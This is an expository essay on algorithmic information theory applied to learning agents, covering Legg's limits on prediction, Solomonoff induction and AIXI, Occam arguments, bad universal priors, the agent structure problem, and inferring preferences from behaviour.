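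The program with the built-in code contains the code's 40 bits and a few dozen bits of instructions. The other two programs contain only instructions. Trying every code can take 2^40 attempts, or about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35,000 years at one attempt per second. The agent with the note needs one attempt. If all three agents remember the code that worked, they have the same 40 bits in memory, but they got them from different places and at very different speeds.

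### Built-in and learned information

Let p be an agent's program, o everything it has observed so far, and M the contents of its memory. If the agent doesn't toss coins, anyone who has p and o can run the program on the observations and obtain M. Therefore

K(M) ≤ K(p) + K(o),

up to a constant. The agent's actions don't appear in the bound because its program and earlier observations determine them.

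Since processing does not create information, M can't contain more information about the environment E than p and o contain together. The chain rule splits this amount into two parts:

I(M:E) ≤ I(p:E) + I(o:E|p),

up to the error terms. I(p:E) is the information built into the program, and I(o:E|p) is what the observations add. An agent can choose where to look, but apart from lucky guesses, new information about the environment can enter only through observation.

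The agent that tries every code also follows this rule. Nobody shows it the code, but the lock's responses are observations too. The agent tries the codes in order, so the number of failures before it succeeds identifies the code. Each failure excludes only one code in about a trillion, yet the whole record has a complexity of about 40 bits.

Other agents divide the 40 bits differently. One could have the first 30 bits built in and try all 1,024 ways to complete them. Another could store 100 random codes, one of which happens to be right. Its list takes 4,000 bits, but picking out the right code takes about 7 more, so the list shares only about 33 bits with the lock. The table's bit counts are approximate and leave out the instructions.

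| Agent | Stored bits | Built-in information about the lock | Learned information | Attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the code built in | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Has the first 30 bits built in | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Stores 100 codes, one of which works | 4,000 | 33 | 7 | 100 |
| Tries every code | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2^40 |
| Reads the note | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 |

If the agent has no note, a limit on attempts sets a minimum for its built-in information about the lock. Every response is the same until the lock opens, so the program alone determines which codes the agent tries. If the agent succeeds within N attempts, the correct code is one of N codes that can be computed from the program. The program must therefore share at least about 40 − log₂ N bits with the lock.

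A policy that covers every possible history doesn't change when the agent learns, because "read the note and enter that code" describes the agent both before and after it has read the note. What changes is the remaining policy, which describes what the agent will do from now on. Once the agent has memorised the code, its remaining policy is "enter this code", which takes 40 bits more to describe than "enter zeros". Learning can increase the remaining policy's complexity by at most the complexity of the observations, up to the error terms.

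Learning can also make an agent simpler. Once the agent with 100 stored codes learns which one works, it can delete the other 99, reducing its memory from 4,000 bits to 40. If an agent thinks for s more steps without new observations, its resulting memory can be computed from its present memory and the number s, so the memory's complexity can rise by at most about log s bits.

### What a predictor must already contain

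With enough attempts, a program that contains no information about the lock can learn any code. But Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable program of any length can learn every environment, even with unlimited time and data.

He considered environments that produce an infinite sequence of bits, and agents that only predict the next bit. A predictor must be a program that gives a prediction for every possible beginning of a sequence. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, even if nobody knows when it has made the last one.

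Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes one for sequences that eventually repeat. For pairs of numbers *a* and *b*, it checks whether the bits so far consist of an arbitrary prefix of length *a* followed by a repeating block of length *b*. It then predicts that the first pattern that fits will continue. This program takes only a few lines, but it can learn a sequence that repeats the same million coin flips forever, because it gets the million bits from observation.

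The limit comes from a diagonal argument, which constructs a sequence to defeat any given predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for its first prediction, before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite bit.
2. Show it this bit, ask for the next prediction, and again write down the opposite.
3. Continue in this way forever.

The predictor is wrong about every bit. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. If the predictor takes 500 bits and the extra instructions take 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 550 bits. A predictor that tosses coins still does essentially no better than chance, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor is less likely to choose.

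Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p can't be one of these, so its complexity is above n. But its complexity is also at most K(p) + c, where c is the constant for the extra instructions. Hence

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor of about this size exists. Its program contains a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. For n = 1,000, h takes at most about 1,021 bits in a self-delimiting code. To predict the bit after the first k, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. Among those h programs, it finds the first, in a fixed order, that matches the k bits observed so far, and predicts that program's next bit. Programs that print only finitely many bits eventually drop out. This leaves a finite number of sequences, and after enough bits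 only one of them still matches the observations.

Without h, the predictor couldn't determine whether to wait for another program or go ahead. The information in h is about which programs keep running, and a predictor may be unable to get it from the sequence it observes.

Even a single sequence can require information of this kind. Legg proved that for every n there is a sequence with a complexity only slightly above n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The proof combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one, which follows whichever of them has made the fewest errors so far. The diagonal argument then gives a sequence on which the combined predictor is always wrong. Each of its errors is also an error by the short predictor it was following, so even the best short predictor never stops making errors.

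Such sequences are extremely slow to compute. One fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints bit n within 2^n steps for all n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one whose output matches those bits. The same method works with any computable limit that grows faster than 2^n. Legg's theorem therefore does not rule out a short program that learns every sequence anyone could generate in practice, but this program would be impractically slow.

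Legg argues that his limit also applies to agents that act, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. For example, an environment could reward an agent for naming the next bit of a sequence. An agent that learns to do this for every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. This limit is compatible with Epstein and Betke's Theorem 3, which allows a different simple agent for each environment.

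It is also impossible to prove that a sufficiently powerful predictor works. Any formal system whose theorems are all true has a threshold, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable systems. For any n above that threshold, the system can't prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search for the proof and print a predictor far more complex than the program itself. The same contradiction rules out a program that computes K.

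### Short definitions that no program can compute

Ray Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, and its definition takes only a few lines. The predictor starts with the weights that the universal prior gives to programs, and discards the programs whose output contradicts the bits observed so far. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that print a 1 next.

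This predictor also learns from very little data. Suppose the shortest program for a sequence has 500 bits, and the predictor always bets on the more probable bit. The programs' total weight is at most 1 at the start, and each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program's weight of 2^(−500) is never removed, so the predictor can make at most 500 errors.

By Legg's theorem, no computable predictor with such a short definition can learn all these sequences. The theorem does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can compute it. A program that did would have to determine which other programs will print another bit.

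The diagonal argument fails against Solomonoff's predictor for the same reason. A program that wrote down the opposite of each prediction would first have to compute the predictions, so the sequence that defeats the predictor isn't computable either. Limiting how long each program may run would make the predictor computable, but then the argument would apply again. The limited predictor would get every prediction wrong on some sequence only slightly more complex than itself.

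In the late 1990s, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents that act. His agent, AIXI, gives each computable environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity. It updates these weights using its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward up to the horizon, averaged over the weighted environments. Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI has a short definition, but no program can compute it.

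AIXI's definition doesn't contain the lock's code, so without a note it has to search like any other agent. A deterministic agent can open at most N of the 2^40 possible locks within N attempts, because it tries the same sequence of codes on each lock until one works. For at least half of the codes, AIXI needs about 550 billion attempts or more. This is one reason it is hard to guarantee in general that an agent will learn fast. Legg notes that in some settings it is impossible to prove that AIXI approaches optimal behaviour as fast as Solomonoff's predictor does.

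Hutter's guarantee is that AIXI's average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a class as the horizon grows, if some general method achieves this in all of them. Locks that allow unlimited attempts form such a class, because the agent can enter the correct code in every cycle after finding it, and the search becomes a negligible share of the cycles. If every lock jams permanently after one wrong code, no agent, including AIXI, can open more than one of the 2^40 locks.

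Epstein and Betke express this guarantee using their stricter set of successful records, in which the best possible continuation always has an expected total reward of at least a fraction τ of the optimum. Under Hutter's condition, AIXI's set shares at least one record with this set once the horizon is long enough. Epstein and Betke call AIXI universal with respect to interaction in this sense. If τ is 0.9 and AIXI needs 2^40 attempts to find the code, failed attempts may take up at most a tenth of the horizon, so the horizon must be at least about 11 trillion cycles.

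In a section on future work, they state the result for every τ without a full proof. For τ below 1, it follows if the optimal average reward doesn't shrink towards zero. AIXI's expected total reward over a long enough horizon is then at least τ times the optimum. In each cycle, at least one possible perception leaves this expected total no lower than before. A record made up of such perceptions belongs to both sets, though it may be very improbable in a random environment.

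### Information as saved time

Each bit of the code that an agent knows halves the number of codes it has to try. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this idea to all tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a mathematical proof. If a solution exists, an agent can find it by trying every possible answer, so learning from earlier tasks can help only by making the agent faster.

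They start from universal search, a method Levin devised in 1973. It runs all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time. If a program of L bits solves a task in T steps, universal search takes about 2^L × T steps. Levin's measure Kt is based on this time. For the lock, a program with the code built in succeeds at once, but universal search must try about 2^40 possible codes to find that program.

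Achille and Soatto measure time in a way that accounts for luck. They divide the number of steps T in each successful path by the probability ν that the solver takes that path. The smallest T/ν is the solver's proper time. For example, an agent could guess the first 10 bits of the code and try every way to complete them. It needs at most 2^30 attempts but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so its proper time is 2^40, the same as for trying every code. Given the solver's probabilities, a deterministic search can find the solution within about twice the proper time.

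Data D from earlier tasks can make a successful path h more probable. If the path's length stays the same, the speed-up is the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

log speed-up = log ν(h|D) − log ν(h).

The right-hand side is the number of bits by which D shortens the description of h, in a code based on the solver's probabilities. If we replace these probabilities with the universal prior, the right-hand side becomes the algorithmic mutual information I(h:D). A hint with 10 bits of the lock's code makes the search 1,024 times faster, and a note with all 40 bits makes it about a trillion times faster.

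I(h:D) can overstate the speed-up because it ignores the time needed to extract the information. Suppose the note contains a scrambled version of the code. Scrambling a code is easy, but the only way to reverse it is to scramble possible codes one by one until the result matches the note. A short program can do this, so the note still shares about 40 bits with the code. The agent needs only one attempt at the lock, but it may first have to test 2^40 codes on its own computer.

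Achille and Soatto also give an upper bound on how much past data can help. If the same process q independently generates the earlier tasks and the new one, the earlier tasks help only by providing information about q. The log speed-up therefore can't exceed K(q), up to the error terms.

For example, a lock factory could set each lock's 40-bit code with new coin tosses. A description of this process takes one line, and seeing earlier codes doesn't help an agent guess the next one. If all the factory's codes begin with the same 16 random bits, the description needs 16 more bits. An agent that has seen a few codes can then learn those bits and search only the remaining 2^24 codes, about 17 million, which is 65,536 times faster than searching them all. Seeing more codes doesn't make the search any faster.

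Achille and Soatto conclude that learning saves the most time when the world is complex, contrary to the usual view that simplicity helps learning. But complexity alone doesn't make learning useful. If a factory took its codes from a secret list of a million coin flips and never used an entry twice, earlier codes would not help predict later ones.

They expect real data to be complex in a more useful way. In written language, the information that one stretch of n tokens (words or parts of words) shares with the next seems to grow in proportion to n^β, with β around 0.8. This pattern, known as Hilberg's law, can arise if a text keeps returning to an unlimited stock of unchanging facts, some of which it mentions far more often than others. Achille and Soatto extend the law to stretches of different lengths and treat the solution to a task as a continuation of the training data. For a solution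 of T tokens and a much larger number n of training tokens, this gives

log speed-up ≈ T^β − βT / n^(1−β),

up to a constant factor. As the amount of training data grows, the log speed-up approaches T^β, so longer solutions benefit more from training.

For solutions of 10,000 tokens, Achille and Soatto suggest about 100,000 training tokens. With that much data, the formula gives a log speed-up of about 785, about half the maximum of about 1,585. They consider 100,000 tokens realistic for adapting an existing model but far too few for training one from scratch, partly because useful facts may be rare in the training data.

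If information saves time, an agent with enough time doesn't need to learn. When brute force takes S steps and the agent has time for only T, the agent needs about log(S/T) bits of information about the solution. For the lock, this is 10 bits if the agent has time for 2^30 attempts, and none if it has time for 2^40.

Achille and Soatto warn that AI models with ever larger computing budgets could reach correct answers by brute force and store less useful information. They recommend penalising models during training for the time they take. They support the warning with a theoretical argument that uses an idealised curve, not with measurements of actual models. The argument also assumes that a wrong answer only wastes time. If a lock jams after one wrong code, more time cannot make up for missing information.

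### Can an agent go on learning?

Learned information also takes up memory. An agent with room for only 20 bits can't retain the lock's code, however often it reads the note. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that an agent is always small compared with its world. The agent should therefore keep adapting instead of settling on one policy.

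They treat the agent as part of its environment. Their example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that all follow the same simple rule. The grid can simulate any computer. An agent in such a world occupies a finite number of cells, which limits its memory.

To measure how well an agent can keep adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity. Let b be the record of its observations and actions. Its interactivity over the next T cycles is

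K(b_future) − K(b_future | b_past),

where b_future covers those T cycles and b_past covers everything before them. It is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. The table gives approximate values, in bits, for agents that enter a code into the lock in each of the next 1,000 cycles.

| Behaviour | K(b_future) | K(b_future \| b_past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
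| Always enters zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps entering the code it has learned | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Enters a new random code each time | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Repeats a list of 1,000 random codes | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The last agent may have had its list built in from the start, and would then score 40,000 bits without learning anything. Interactivity therefore measures how much complex behaviour an agent can sustain predictably, which isn't quite the same as learning. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity indicates an ability to adapt continually, but call this claim speculative.

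An agent's capacity provably sets both an upper and a lower bound on its maximum interactivity. The upper bound is easiest to see for an agent that observes only its own actions. Such an agent's present memory determines everything it will do, so its future behaviour can't be much more complex than that memory.

If the agent observes an outside world, some of its interactivity may come from that world. Suppose the world keeps repeating the same sequence of a million coin flips, and the agent copies each one. By the definition, the agent's interactivity is about a million bits, although it needs hardly any memory. The bound therefore makes most sense for behaviour that the agent generates itself.

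Since no program can compute interactivity, Lewandowski and colleagues replace complexity with prediction error. The agent has a predictor that estimates its future observations and actions. They freeze one copy of the predictor and let another keep learning. The approximate interactivity is the total squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy. They prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if the predictor stops changing, both copies make the same errors and the difference is zero.

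One test of the measure used agents that observed only their own actions. A neural network produced the actions, and a linear predictor predicted them. The network was trained to produce actions that the predictor would get wrong if frozen but could predict if it kept learning.

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions, sustained their interactivity, and their actions formed waves that changed over time. Adding layers increased interactivity considerably, and widening them helped only slightly. Networks that used ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. With enough units, a ReLU network can compute anything that a linear network can, so these networks probably failed because of how they learned, not because they couldn't represent a suitable policy.

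## Does simplicity make an agent general, or give it a model and a planner?

An agent with limited experience can usually find many policies that would have succeeded so far, so it needs a way to choose among them. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI give the most weight to hypotheses with short programs. People who favour short programs often expect them to keep succeeding in new situations. Some also expect that a short program that succeeds widely must contain a model of the world and a search for good actions.

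### Why a short program rarely succeeds by luck

Suppose somebody draws chess opponents at random from a large pool. A program that fails against a share ε of the pool beats m of them in a row with probability (1 − ε)^m. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, so the probability that any program this short fails that often and still beats all m opponents is less than

2^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^m.

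If a 3,000-bit program has beaten 1,000 opponents and we accept a one in 1,000 risk of being wrong, the Occam argument guarantees a win rate of only about 12 per cent against the whole pool. After 100,000 wins, the guarantee rises to about 98 per cent. A list of winning moves against those 100,000 opponents would take about 20 million bits, and the argument would guarantee almost nothing about the next opponent.

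The bound covers all short programs at once, so it holds no matter how someone found the successful one. It requires that the draws be independent and that later opponents come from the same pool. An agent whose actions change what it meets next can violate both conditions.

The program need not be the shortest one that fits. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest is intractable, so computer scientists defined "Occam algorithms", which may return a longer one. If the true rule has ℓ bits and there are m examples, the returned rule may have up to ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is below 1. With c = 1 and α = 1/2, a 100-bit rule and four million examples allow 200,000 bits. Even at that length, any rule that fits all the examples almost certainly has an error rate of at most 5 per cent.

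The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that the argument uses only the number of hypotheses. A list of equally many complicated hypotheses would give the same bound, so he proposed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypothesis, because descriptions can always get longer. More importantly, the list must contain the true rule or something close to it, so a list of complicated hypotheses works only for someone who has a reason to expect the rule to be on it. Someone who knows nothing about the rule can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until a hypothesis fits.

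Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann that the argument gives no reason to think simple hypotheses more likely to be true. If every possible rule is equally likely, no learning method does better than guessing on average (the "no free lunch" theorem). Their practical example is neural networks, which favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. The networks learn simple functions well but do poorly on the vast majority, which are complex. The networks' success depends on the data having a simple structure, and the Occam argument doesn't explain why so much of the data people care about has one.

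A rule that fits noisy data exactly has to record the noise. The minimum description length principle instead minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the data described with its help, which Grünwald and Vitányi call a formal version of Occam's razor. It can still choose wrongly. Suppose a coin lands on zero 20 times in a row. "Always zero" is a short rule that needs no further bits to describe the data, while "fair coin" needs 20, so the principle picks "always zero". But if only one coin in a billion has a zero on both sides, the coin is almost a thousand times more likely to be fair. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* discusses a case of this kind. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* adds that when two rules both shorten the total description, the one that shortens it more can be the worse model.

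### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that an agent should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least, whatever its length. He describes the world with a vocabulary, a finite set of facts that can be true or false. A statement is a set of facts that can hold together, and its length is the number of facts in it. Its extension is the set of all statements that include it, and its weakness is the size of that extension. "It is raining" is weaker than "it is raining and cold" because more statements include it.

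A task consists of situations, which are incomplete descriptions of the world, and the correct ways to complete them. A hypothesis solves the task if it permits all the correct completions of those situations and no others. The agent is given only a small task, and the aim is for its hypothesis to also solve a larger task that contains the small one.

In Bennett's example, there are 11 facts and six possible complete descriptions of the world. Two hypotheses solve the small task. One is the single fact z, which holds in two of the six descriptions. The other is the pair of facts j and k, which hold together in four. An agent that prefers short hypotheses picks z, and one that prefers weak hypotheses picks j and k.

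Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. If n completions lie outside the small task, any subset of them might be correct, which gives 2^n possible subsets. A hypothesis that permits w of these completions permits every completion in 2^w of these subsets. Bennett therefore puts its probability of solving the larger task at 2^w / 2^n, which is highest for the weakest hypothesis. In the example, n is 3. The hypothesis z permits none of the three and gets a probability of 1/8, while the other hypothesis permits two and gets 4/8.

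This count doesn't match Bennett's own definition of solving a task. A hypothesis that permits two of the three completions is exactly right for only one of the eight subsets, the one containing just those two. The hypothesis z, which permits none of them, is also exactly right for only one, the empty subset. If all eight subsets are equally likely, the two hypotheses do equally well, as the no free lunch theorem would suggest. The number 2^w counts the cases in which a hypothesis permits every correct completion, even if it also permits incorrect ones. By that standard, the best hypothesis permits everything in new situations, which gives an agent no guidance. Weakness does help in the example if every new situation has a correct completion, because z would then always be wrong.

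Bennett's experiments used the stricter standard. Each trial used the 16 strings that pair a four-bit input with its four-bit result under binary addition or multiplication. The program saw some of these strings as examples, formed two hypotheses that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest, and used each to restore a missing bit in all 16 strings. The table gives the share of trials in which it restored all 16 correctly.

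| Operation | Examples | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

With 14 examples of addition, the margins of error are about 10 percentage points, so the difference is too large to be chance. But the tasks are tiny, and Bennett measured length in propositional logic, where a formula for addition may be much longer than a program for it. Weakness alone can't explain the success, because the hypothesis "restore the 14 examples as shown and allow anything elsewhere" is weaker than any that also restores the other two strings correctly. The weakest hypothesis can restore all 16 only if some restriction excludes hypotheses like this, so the success depends partly on that restriction.

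In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) goes further and argues that differences in complexity come from the "abstraction layer", meaning whatever interprets the descriptions. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single fact can express each hypothesis, so all hypotheses have length one. But this measure gives every fact the same length. Picking one fact from a vocabulary of a million takes 20 bits, and with infinitely many facts there is no limit on the bits needed. The interpreter determines which hypotheses have short binary descriptions, but only a few can have them on any machine, so the Occam argument still holds.

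Bennett also suggests that simple hypotheses may often generalise because they are weak, not because they are simple. Weakness could explain both why they generalise and why they are short, if engineers and natural selection tend to produce vocabularies in which weak hypotheses have short forms. He argues that they do but doesn't prove it. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* makes the related criticism that Solomonoff's method evaluates a hypothesis by its syntax because syntax is easy to formalise, when what matters is what the hypothesis implies about the world.

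### When the choice of machine matters

Changing the universal machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, which is harmless for a learner with plenty of data. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the learner needs about 13,500 more examples for the Occam argument to guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent. Solomonoff's predictor, which makes at most 500 errors on a sequence with a 500-bit program, makes at most 1,500 on the new machine, a small increase over millions of predictions. The constant matters when it exceeds the difference in complexity between two hypotheses and there is too little data to separate them, because the new machine can then reverse which one is simpler.

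More data may not correct an agent's beliefs, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can therefore keep a bad starting belief forever.

Suppose a left lever pays 0.1 every time and a right lever pays 1. To make AIXI always pull the left one, Leike and Hutter would construct a "dogmatic" prior in these steps:

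1. Take an ordinary universal prior, and define a new environment that behaves exactly as that prior predicts while the agent keeps pulling left. After any other action, it pays nothing forever.
2. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply all the original weights by ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the new environment has about 99 per cent of the total weight.
3. While the agent pulls left, the new environment and the original prior make identical predictions. No observation can change their relative weights.
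4. Since the agent is about 99 per cent sure that any other action ends all rewards, it expects at most 0.0099 per cycle from pulling right. It keeps pulling left as long as the original prior expects that to pay more than 0.01.

The right lever would give ten times as much reward, but AIXI never tries it. Programs for the original machine need only 7 more bits on the new one. In the other direction, programs need descriptions of the original machine, the favoured policy and ε, which might add a few hundred bits. Kolmogorov expected differences of that size even between reasonable machines, so requiring small constants would not exclude the new machine.

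Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference" prior, for an agent that values rewards from only a fixed number of cycles. If there are 1,000 cycles with two possible actions each, the new machine reads the first 1,000 bits of every program as a mask. Where the mask has a 1, the machine sends the environment the action the agent didn't choose. All masks are equally likely, so the agent expects the environment to receive random actions whatever it does, and it rates all policies equally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel" prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from acting.

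These priors also undermine a common way to rank agents. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test's prior is defined by the same universal machine as AIXI's. With a different machine, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum, and with some machines a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

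Leike and Hutter call the machines in their constructions unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily other machines can simulate them and found that no stable set of weights exists.

Exploration can correct some bad priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Such an agent would eventually try the right lever. But exploration can be disastrous in an environment with traps, and Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful. They also show that the prior does no lasting harm if the agent sees the full state, can always return to any state, and cares about an ever more distant future.

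### Does a short, successful program have to plan?

Leike and Hutter also show that an agent can score well without planning. A table can store AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first k cycles. If later rewards make up less than 1 per cent of the total, the table's Legg–Hutter score is within one percentage point of AIXI's. So a high score doesn't guarantee any particular internal structure.

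Alex Altair, one of the researchers who proved the n log m theorem, asks what further conditions would guarantee agent structure. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he provisionally describes an ideal agent as having three parts. A world model starts out uninformed and is updated from observations. A planning module uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions. A representation of the agent's values determines which outcome it prefers. The agent structure problem is to determine when successful behaviour implies that a policy contains something like these parts.

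Altair proposes to run every policy in a class of environments and discard the policies that perform poorly or whose descriptions are too long. The environments have to be diverse, because if they were all mazes without loops, the rule "keep to the left wall" would solve every one without a model or a plan.

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. With one-bit observations and two possible actions, a table that covers up to t observations takes 2^(t+1) − 1 bits.

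| Observations | Bits in the table |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 2.1 million |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion |
| 80 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 300 | 4 × 10^90 |

The parameters of an eight-billion-parameter language model take up 128 billion bits. That is enough space for a table that lists a one-bit action for every possible history of up to 35 one-bit observations. If each observation and each action were a byte, the table could only cover histories of up to four observations. A program that searches for good actions doesn't need to grow this way as histories get longer, because it works out each action when the history occurs.

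A length limit excludes only tables that have no shorter description. Altair suggests that if a successful table can be compressed, the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy. It is an open question whether that structure includes a model and a planner. Perfect chess gives some support for the idea that it does, since the shortest programs anyone would think to write for it contain the rules and an exhaustive search. The thermostat and the small number that opens a lock are counterexamples, because they succeed in narrow environments with neither.

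Success at a wider range of goals strengthens the case that an agent has a model, but not that it has a planner. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that the policy of an agent that succeeds at enough goals encodes a model of its environment, whether or not the agent plans with it. A length limit could exclude a program that lists an action for each goal, but that wouldn't prove that the shorter programs search with a model.

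Altair hopes for a theorem that, as policies run for longer, meet a higher standard and face a tighter length limit, the minimum amount of agent structure among those that qualify should rise towards that of the ideal agent. The length limit must always leave room for the ideal agent itself, or no good policy would qualify. Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the amount of agent structure, and the performance measure and the class of environments are also undecided. The result might depend on how fast each condition tightens. There might also be a whole family of perfect policies without any agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

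### Measuring the distance from an ideal agent

One proposal defines agent structure by algorithmic information. Let A be the program of an ideal agent and p the program of some policy. The distance from A to p is K(p|A), the number of bits needed to turn A into p. The argument is that very few programs behave like A, so if p behaves like A and is only slightly longer, p is probably a slightly modified version of A.

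The coding theorem gives this some support. Suppose A takes 10,000 bits and is the shortest program for its behaviour over some fixed period. If 2^k programs of 10,050 bits behaved the same way, the behaviour would also have a description of about 10,050 − k bits. Since A is the shortest, k can't be much above 50. Almost 2^50 programs consist of A and about 50 unused bits, so these make up a substantial share of the total, up to a constant factor that could be large.

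The support depends on A being the shortest program for its behaviour. If a shorter program without a planner does the same thing, versions of that program will be more common than versions of A. The agent structure problem is meant to settle this point. The count also covers only programs that behave exactly like A, and there may be far more that succeed about as often but behave differently.

A small distance K(p|A) also doesn't show that a program p resembles the ideal agent A. K(p|A) is never much larger than K(p), so every simple program is close to A. A 200-bit thermostat is at most about 200 bits from A, although it has no planner. The distance in the other direction, K(A|p), does show the difference, because describing A still takes almost 10,000 bits when the thermostat is given.

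### Goals and planning from behaviour alone

Even if somebody knows that an agent has goals and a planner, simplicity may not reveal which goals it has. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Suppose a chess player usually plays well but sometimes loses its queen by mistake. A reasonable observer would say that the player wants to win and plans imperfectly. These explanations fit its moves equally well:

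| Planner | Reward function | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Produces this policy for any reward | Zero for everything | The player wants nothing and would make these moves anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the policy makes, 0 for others | The player wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the policy makes, 0 for others | The player hates these moves and always does what it hates most |
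| The reasonable planner, but with the sign of its input reversed | The reasonable reward function with its sign reversed | The player wants to lose and pursues the opposite of what it wants |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the first three explanations degenerate. A few instructions are enough to build each of them from the policy. A few instructions are also enough to recover the policy from any pair, by applying its planner to its reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. If the policy takes 10,000 bits and the instructions never take more than 50, every pair takes at least 9,950 bits and the degenerate ones take at most 10,050. The reversed explanation differs from the reasonable one only by two changes of sign.

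More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. An assistant that tries to serve the player's goals could therefore lose at least half as much reward as it would in the worst possible case, whatever policy it follows. The result also depends on the choice of machine, since a language could encode the reasonable explanation in one bit. It holds for languages in which the instructions above are short.

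Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that, for humans, the reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions count as mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's answers may change with the order of the questions. After thousands of years of study, nobody has found a simple way to separate people's goals from their errors.

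One objection is that these arguments show only that the reasonable explanation is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy. The shortest program for a person's policy might work by applying the person's planner to their goals. The shortest descriptions of the degenerate explanations would then contain those goals too, because those explanations contain the policy. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that the reasonable explanation determines both the policy and a detailed record of the person's mistakes. Describing both takes more bits than describing the policy alone, unless there is a simple way to compute that record from the policy.

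By the chain rule, the reasonable explanation takes about K(π) + K(p,R|π) bits, where π is the policy, p the planner and R the reward function. The dispute is about the size of the second term. If it is 300 bits, the universal prior gives the degenerate explanations at least 2^250 times the weight of the reasonable one. If it is close to zero, as the reply claims, all the explanations have about the same complexity, so simplicity still gives no reason to choose the reasonable one.

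Another reply is that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where it works well. One could reverse the signs in a physical theory in two places, and the razor would have just as much trouble ruling out the result. But two physical theories that make identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. The reasonable explanation of a player's moves and its reversal also predict the same moves, but an assistant would help the player to win under one and to lose under the other. To choose between them, the assistant needs an assumption about people, such as that they rarely pursue the opposite of what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because observing behaviour can't establish them.
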